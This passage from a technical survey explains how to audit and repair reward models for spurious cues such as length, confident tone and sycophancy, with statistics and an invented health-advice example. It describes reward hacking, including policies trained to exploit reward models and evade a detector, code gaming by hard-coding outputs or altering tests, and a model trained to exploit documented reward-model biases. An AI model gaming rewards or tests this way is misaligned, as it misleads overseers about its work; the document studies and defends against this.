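- Twelve showed that the policy improved but did not report changes in a stated list of other spurious features.
- Thirteen did not measure the policy's true reward at all.

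No method in the survey measured the policy's confidence, even though penalising length can discourage hedging. But the survey does not show that the repairs failed, because the researchers judged the methods by a standard they had set themselves, and many of the methods predate that standard.

Lamparth and colleagues mainly recommend testing the repaired reward model in a small optimisation run before relying on it. The run can use best-of-N selection or a short period of reinforcement learning. The developer compares the resulting responses with those from an identical run against the original reward model, measuring correctness and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They also recommend reporting the spread of the scores and repeating the test with at least two reference policies from different model families.

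This information is provably sufficient to tell the four outcomes apart if the developer can measure true reward and has a complete list of the spurious features. In practice, a clean result rules out substitution only among the features the developer tracked. The method also compares averages, so it would miss a repair that made some answers overconfident and others too hesitant.

A short training run may also stop before the policy finds a cue. Best-of-N selection has a similar limit, because 64 samples have only about a 6 percent chance of including a response that the reference policy writes once in 1,000 attempts. Longer training could still make that response common.

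### Removing a direction from the reward model's activations

The other repair that Lamparth's team re-tested came from Fein and colleagues, who edit the reward model's internal activations instead of its final score. For length, it works as follows:

1. Collect verbose and concise versions of correct answers to the same questions.
2. Record the reward model's final-layer activation at the end of each answer, just before it becomes a score.
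3. Subtract the average activation for the concise answers from the average for the verbose ones, and scale the result to a length of one. This gives a direction p associated with verbosity.
4. When scoring a new response with activation h, remove the part of h that lies along that direction:

edited h = h − α(p · h)p

Setting α to 1 removes the whole component. The developer does not have to retrain the reward model or specify how length affects the score. Each hedging pair contains the same answer with and without an expression of uncertainty.

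This worked fairly well for length. On RewardBench 2, the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and response length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. For Skywork-Llama-8B, which had penalised verbose answers on the mathematics problems, it rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. That is the right direction for a model with a bias against verbose answers, so a correlation closer to zero is not always the goal.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent after the length repair. Fein and colleagues conclude that the repairs did not significantly harm the reward models, but they tested only whether accuracy had fallen by less than 5 percentage points. This standard is lenient because the top five models on the leaderboard are only about 5 points apart.

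The best repair strength varied between models. To test calibration, the researchers labelled answers as low, medium or high confidence and checked whether each reward model preferred higher labels on the questions it could answer correctly. Removing the directions associated with these labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, whose preference for confidence had evidently contained useful information. Setting α to 1.5 left almost no correlation in either model.

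The researchers could not find an edit strength that worked for sycophancy. Edits that made a reward model less likely to favor agreement with a user's wrong answer also made it less likely to favor agreement with a right one, or had other drawbacks. The researchers suggest that agreement and useful information lie along the same direction in the model's activations, so a linear edit removes both.

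The closest experiment to policy training was best-of-N selection with 64 candidates per prompt. On 512 AlpacaEval prompts, the length repair reduced the average within-prompt correlation between score and length from 0.10 to 0.04, ignoring the sign. A judge's length-adjusted preference for the selected responses improved with four of the five reward models. On mathematics problems, the average accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent.

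These results are better than those of the curve-fitting repair in the same setting. But for the chat test, the researchers built a new direction from other AlpacaEval prompts instead of reusing the one from mathematics, so a developer may need suitable pairs for each kind of task. They also did not report whether the selected responses became more confident or sycophantic, so the evidence does not meet the standard later set by Lamparth's team, which includes several of the same researchers.

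### Training a policy to exploit the reward model

Training a policy against a reward model can also be a way to search for spurious cues. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a policy, the Hacker, to exploit a fixed reward model, and a detector, the Auditor, to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal activations. The Hacker earned reward for a high score and lost some if the Auditor flagged its response, so it had to keep finding exploits that the Auditor did not yet recognise.

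A high-scoring response is not necessarily an exploit. To choose examples for the detector, the researchers compared each of the Hacker's responses with a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt, and calculated

suspicion = (1 − C) × G

G measures how far the Hacker's response outscored the preferred one, relative to the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. C measures whether, inside the reward model, the Hacker's response differed from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred response did. The most suspicious responses therefore had very high scores but differed from the rejected response in a different direction. The detector's examples of genuine quality were preferred responses that had also passed a separate check for the task.

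The researchers then trained a new policy against the reward model, multiplying each score by a power of the detector's estimate that the response was genuine. They tested this on sycophancy, length and code gaming, in which a policy passes programming tests by writing the expected outputs into its code or changing the tests. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were as follows.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Original reward model | Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | Original reward model with detector |
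|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Code gaming rate | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

The detector gave the best results, and the policy was about as helpful with the detector as without it. But retraining the reward model on the Hacker's responses achieved between 64 and 85 percent of the detector's reductions. Much of the benefit therefore came from examples that a policy had produced under optimisation, which an auditor doesn't have before training.

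In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), retraining the reward model on discovered exploits did not prevent reward hacking in experiments on clinical counselling and creative writing. The reward model's test accuracy was 78.48 percent before retraining and 78.61 percent afterwards, so ordinary testing would not have shown whether the repair had worked. Adding penalties during the policy's training, as new exploits appeared in its responses, worked better. However, this method cannot find an exploit before the policy has used it.

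The detector's accuracy is hard to judge from the published figures. Beigi and colleagues report that, among responses with high reward scores, it misclassified between 4 and 9 percent of genuine responses and exploits. Elsewhere they give its average AUC as 0.82, which is too low to fit those error rates on the same test cases. The two figures must therefore come from different tests, and the AUC may be closer to what a developer would see.

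The detector also worked less well on exploits it hadn't been trained on. When the researchers trained it on sycophancy and tested it on length, or the reverse, its AUC was between 0.75 and 0.77. When either the training or the test involved code gaming, its AUC on the new exploit was between 0.55 and 0.62, not much better than chance. The Hacker's behaviour transferred more readily between exploits. Training the Hacker only on code gaming raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2 to 58.7 percent, so an optimisation run on one kind of task can reveal problems in another.

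Before training the final policy, a developer could use the Hacker alone, read its highest-scoring responses, and test its exploits in the same way as any other suspected cue. This requires a full reinforcement learning run, and a different policy might find different exploits.

Like slice discovery, the detector can miss flattery that annotators preferred, because those responses would count as genuinely good unless the separate check removed them. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that fixing flaws in the preference data may require other methods.

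### A policy that has read about the biases

A policy may also exploit a bias because its training data described that bias. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up documents about 52 fictional biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases, using a simulated reward model that had them. The model also began to exploit the other five much more often, although this second stage never rewarded it for doing so. It also exploited new biases described only in a prompt. Versions not trained on the documents did this far less. The experiment does not show that ordinary training would produce such a model, because the researchers deliberately rewarded it for exploiting dozens of documented biases. But it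 does show that a policy's behaviour can depend on information about reward models in its training data or prompt, as well as on the scores it receives. An audit of the reward model alone would not detect this dependence.

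## An audit procedure with a worked example

An auditor can use the procedure below to find, measure and retest cues. It combines methods from several studies and is not a published standard.

1. Record who compared the responses, which models wrote them and what the annotators saw. List the confounds that could result.
2. Search for cues that are not on the list, using prompts set aside for the search.
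3. Measure each candidate with counterfactual pairs built from new prompts.
4. Compare accuracy across subgroups and on data from other sources.
5. Plant known cues and count how many the audit finds.
6. Run a small optimisation against the reward model and any trial repair, and look for changes in features that the repair did not target.
7. Decide whether to repair the reward model, retrain it or proceed.

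The example in these steps, including all its numbers, is invented. A developer has trained a reward model to score answers to health questions. The model gives higher scores to answers with a confident tone, but the developer does not know this yet.

### Confounds and candidates

The training data are 40,000 comparisons by crowdworkers without medical training. In many pairs, a stronger language model wrote one response and a weaker model wrote the other, and the stronger model writes more assertively. Annotators who cannot check medical facts may also trust an answer that sounds confident. Either of these could make a confident tone predict the label.

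To check, the developer needs a simple measure of tone. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) provides word lists that would work. The hedges include "might", "perhaps" and "unclear", and the boosters include "clearly" and "definitely". A word does not count if any of the three tokens before it is a negation.

By this measure, the more confident response won 58 percent of the comparisons in the training data. When the same model had written both responses, the more confident one won 54 percent, so the identity of the writer accounts for about half of the advantage over an even split. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) audits preference data with this kind of check, which it calls a path test. It also lists each result in an evidence table with the assumption behind it. The assumption here is that pairs from a single model are otherwise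 similar to the rest.

The developer then runs an automatic search five times on the same set of prompts. Together with the list of confounds, this yields 20 candidates, and confident tone appears in four of the five runs. The developer repeats the search because a single run can mislead. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), an automated auditor examined language models in which the researchers had instilled a hidden bias. In about a quarter of the sessions, it reported a bias in favour of nuclear energy that nobody had instilled.

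Even a candidate cue that recurs is only a guess until it passes a test on new data. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language-model searches reported false patterns of behaviour. Without a statistical correction, between 40 and 95 percent of the reported patterns were false. Using half the budget for fresh data and applying a correction lowered the rate to about the 10 percent target, but the searches then found 36 percent fewer true patterns on average. The searches examined generative models, so the rates for reward models may differ.

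The developer also writes down the tests and the decision rule before seeing any results. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026), a study of bias in fact-checking language models, recommends this after three of its own apparent findings failed further testing.

### How many pairs to test

The number of pairs needed depends on the smallest effect the developer wants to detect. The developer chooses 0.2 points, which would raise the favoured version's predicted win rate from 50 to 55 percent in an otherwise even comparison. When β is 0.1, even this small difference would lead an optimal policy to produce the favoured version about seven times as often as an otherwise equal one.

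Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a sample-size formula for paired comparisons. A reward model normally returns the same score whenever it reads the same response, so the terms for random variation in answers drop out, leaving

n = (z_α/2 + z_power)² × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the smallest effect of interest and σ is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. The two z values set the risk of a false alarm and the chance of detecting a real effect. A pilot with 50 pairs gives σ = 1.2. For one candidate, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detection,

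n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.2² / 0.2² ≈ 283 pairs

With 20 candidates, this risk is too high. If none had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. With a Bonferroni correction, each candidate must pass at 5/20 = 0.25 percent. That raises the first z value to 3.02:

n = (3.02 + 0.84)² × 1.2² / 0.2² ≈ 538 pairs

Testing 20 candidates instead of one therefore nearly doubles the number of pairs needed for each. Detecting an effect half as large would quadruple that number, to about 2,150. The developer chooses 600 pairs per candidate.

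The formula assumes independent pairs, so each pair comes from a different prompt. If the developer used three responses to each of 200 prompts, and differences for the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, the 600 pairs would carry as much information as 300 independent ones. Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark.

### Measuring the candidates

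The developer rewrites each response twice, so that the rewriter's habits affect both versions, and subtracts the score of the hedged version from that of the confident one. The average difference is 0.42 points. Its standard error is 1.2 / √600 = 0.049, so the 95 percent confidence interval is

0.42 ± 1.96 × 0.049 = 0.32 to 0.52

The table shows the five candidates with the smallest p-values. For simplicity, all have the same standard deviation.

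| Candidate (invented data) | Mean difference | p-value | p-value × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident tone | 0.42 | < 0.0001 | < 0.001 |
| Advice to see a doctor | 0.19 | 0.0001 | 0.002 |
| Section headings | 0.14 | 0.004 | 0.09 |
| Technical drug names | 0.12 | 0.014 | 0.29 |
| Opening with sympathy | 0.10 | 0.041 | 0.82 |

All five would pass an uncorrected test at 5 percent, but only the first two pass with the Bonferroni correction. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient, limiting the expected share of false findings among those reported. It compares the third-smallest p-value with 3/20 × 0.05 = 0.0075, so headings would pass too. A developer might use it to choose candidates for further study and keep the stricter correction for changes to the reward model. As Chandrahas (2026) points out in *evalci*, a software package for such tests, either method must count every comparison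 made, which here means all 20 and not just the five reported.

Clinicians then read a sample of the answers to judge whether either effect is spurious. They find that the advice to see a doctor is usually appropriate, so the developer leaves that effect alone. The clinicians see no reason for an answer's tone to matter when its content and the strength of the evidence stay the same.

Two controls check the measurement. Paraphrasing the responses without changing their tone should have no average effect, and the measured effect is −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08). Replacing a safe dose with a dangerous one should lower the score, and it does. *From Leniency to Suspicion* shows why both controls matter. Five of the 11 models it tested failed basic checks of this kind, and training changed their reactions to a meaningless emoji as much as their reactions to a person's job.

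A reward model's preference for confident answers can be mostly a penalty on hedging. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes earlier research in which reward models penalised hedges but scored plain statements above emphatic ones. To separate the two effects, the developer adds a plain version of each answer. Moving from hedged to plain raises the score by 0.31 points, and moving from plain to confident raises it by a further 0.11.

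Failed rewrites would make these effects look smaller. Wang and colleagues found that their rewriters added the requested feature at least 91 percent of the time for 16 of 17 features, but only 77 percent of the time for the remaining one. If only 77 percent of rewrites succeeded, a real effect of 0.42 would appear as about 0.32.

### Subgroups and a second source of labels

Next, the developer takes 400 questions for which clinicians have identified a correct and an incorrect answer. Each answer comes in a direct and a hedged version, giving four comparisons per question. The table shows how often the reward model scores the correct answer higher.

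| Invented data | Incorrect answer is direct | Incorrect answer is hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is direct | 82% | 91% |
| Correct answer is hedged | 69% | 81% |

Hedging the correct answer costs 13 percentage points when the incorrect answer is direct. Of the 400 questions, the reward model gets 60 wrong only when the correct answer is hedged and 8 wrong only when it is direct. The standard error is

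√(60 + 8 − (60 − 8)² / 400) / 400 = 0.020

which gives an interval of 9 to 17 points. Treating the two groups as unrelated would give a standard error of 0.030.

An ordinary test set could hide this weakness. If the correct answer were more direct in 40 percent of the pairs, more hedged in 10 percent and similar in tone in the rest, overall accuracy would be about 84 percent.

The developer also collects 500 new comparisons from crowdworkers and 500 from clinicians. The reward model's ranking matches the crowdworkers' choice in 74 percent of their comparisons and the clinicians' choice in 66 percent of theirs, a gap of 8 points with an interval from 2 to 14. Tone may explain part of the gap, but clinicians also notice medical errors that crowdworkers miss.

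### How many cues the audit misses

A colleague now plants 20 cues, one at a time, by adding 0.4 points to the score of every response that contains the cue. Ten are easy to point to, such as a stock phrase or a table. The other ten are diffuse qualities, such as formality, which a language model grades. The auditors, who do not know what the cues are, repeat the search and the measurements and find 16 of the 20.

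For so few trials, the Wilson interval is more reliable than the usual formula for a percentage. With p = 0.8, n = 20 and z = 1.96, its midpoint and half-width are

(p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n) = 0.896 / 1.192 = 0.75

z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n) = 0.200 / 1.192 = 0.17

The detection rate is therefore between 58 and 92 percent. Finding all 20 planted cues would have raised the lower limit only to 84 percent. To raise it to 95 percent, the developer would have to plant 73 cues and find them all.

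The average also combines two different detection rates. The auditors found all ten obvious cues but only six of the ten diffuse ones (interval 31 to 83 percent). A bonus of 0.4 points is about eight times the test's standard error, so the test would almost never miss it. The four missed cues must therefore have been absent from the list of candidates.

This makes an empty search hard to interpret, such as the one that Wang and colleagues ran on medical advice for common health issues.

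### A repair that passes the audit

The developer tries a simple repair. A classifier grades each response from 0 (hedged) to 1 (confident), and the developer subtracts 0.42 times that grade from the reward model's score.

On new counterfactual pairs, the effect of tone is now 0.03 points (−0.07 to 0.13). The whole interval is within the 0.2-point limit that the developer set in advance. The gap between subgroups has shrunk from 13 points to 1, and average accuracy over the four kinds of comparison has risen from 81 to 82 percent. An auditor who stopped here would wrongly approve the repair.

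The problem appears when the developer runs best-of-16 selection with each version of the reward model, sampling answers from the policy that will later be trained. The prompts are 500 ordinary health questions and 500 in which the user suggests a wrong explanation for a symptom. Clinicians grade the selected answers.

| Measure (invented data) | Average response | Best of 16, original score | Best of 16, repaired score | Change due to repair (95% interval) |
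|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges per 100 words | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.9 | +0.5 (0.4 to 0.6) |
| Length in words | 210 | 226 | 232 | +6 (−2 to 14) |
| Accuracy, ordinary questions | 71% | 88% | 86% | −2 points (−5 to 1) |
| Agreement with the wrong suggestion | 20% | 27% | 33% | +6 points (2 to 10) |

The repair restored hedging but increased sycophancy. After the repair, 62 selected answers newly agreed with the user's mistake and 32 stopped doing so, a net increase of 30 in 500. The reward model had always favoured agreement, but the search missed this cue. Answers that agree with the user's guess also tend to hedge ("it could well be that"), so the penalty for hedging had been limiting sycophancy. This is bias substitution, and the earlier tests could not reveal it because none measured agreement.

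Lamparth and colleagues suggest treating a change as real if it exceeds its standard error times the chosen z value, meaning that its confidence interval excludes zero. They do not correct for the number of features tracked, because they would rather raise a false alarm than miss a substitution. The rise in agreement would still be significant after a correction, since its p-value is about 0.002, or about 0.007 after multiplying by four, the number of measures in the table.

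The developer also draws a second set of 16 responses per prompt and selects again with the original score. Agreement changes by less than one point. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar null test, comparing two samples from the same model to see how much a measurement varies when the model has not changed.

The accuracy result is inconclusive. By the sample-size formula, an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point change would require about 2,270 questions, and clinicians would have to grade two answers to most of them. With only 16 samples per prompt, the run can also miss rare cues.

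Finally, the developer repeats the run with a policy from a different model family, as Lamparth and colleagues recommend. With this policy, the repair changes agreement by only 1 point (−3 to 5), so the harm may depend on which policy is used.

### Repair, retrain or proceed

Before the first measurement, the developer writes down a decision rule with two conditions. The effect of every cue judged spurious must be within 0.2 points of zero, and the small optimisation must not show an unwanted change in any tracked feature. If the original reward model meets both conditions, the developer proceeds. If only a repaired version does, the developer uses that version. Otherwise the developer retrains.

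The original model fails the first condition because it rewards a confident tone. The repaired version corrects this but fails the second condition. A direct test of the missed cue then changes the user's suggestion while keeping the response fixed. It shows that agreeing with the suggestion adds 0.55 points (0.45 to 0.65), a larger effect than any of the original 20 candidates had.

A fixed rule for choosing a repair would not have prevented the increase in sycophancy. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* stratifies by a spurious feature if it is present in more than 60 percent of the data, deletes it automatically if it is a removable surface feature, and otherwise subtracts its contribution from the scores. In the example, only about half the responses contain hedges, so the rule would not stratify. Deleting the hedges could make an answer false, for instance by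 changing "this drug may cause drowsiness" to "this drug causes drowsiness". The rule would therefore choose subtraction, which is the repair that increased sycophancy.

The developer therefore retrains the reward model, starting by addressing the two confounds from the first step. Clinicians relabel some of the comparisons, and each new pair contains two responses that come from the same language model and have a similar tone. Some of the new prompts include a mistaken suggestion from the user, so that the reward model can learn from the labels to prefer a correction.

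The retrained model needs its own audit, with a list of candidates agreed on before it begins. The audit also needs new test prompts, because the developer used the old ones to choose a remedy. Testing 21 candidates with 600 pairs each requires another 12,600 pairs. The Bonferroni threshold falls from 0.25 to 0.24 percent, but 600 pairs per candidate are still enough to detect an effect of 0.2 points.
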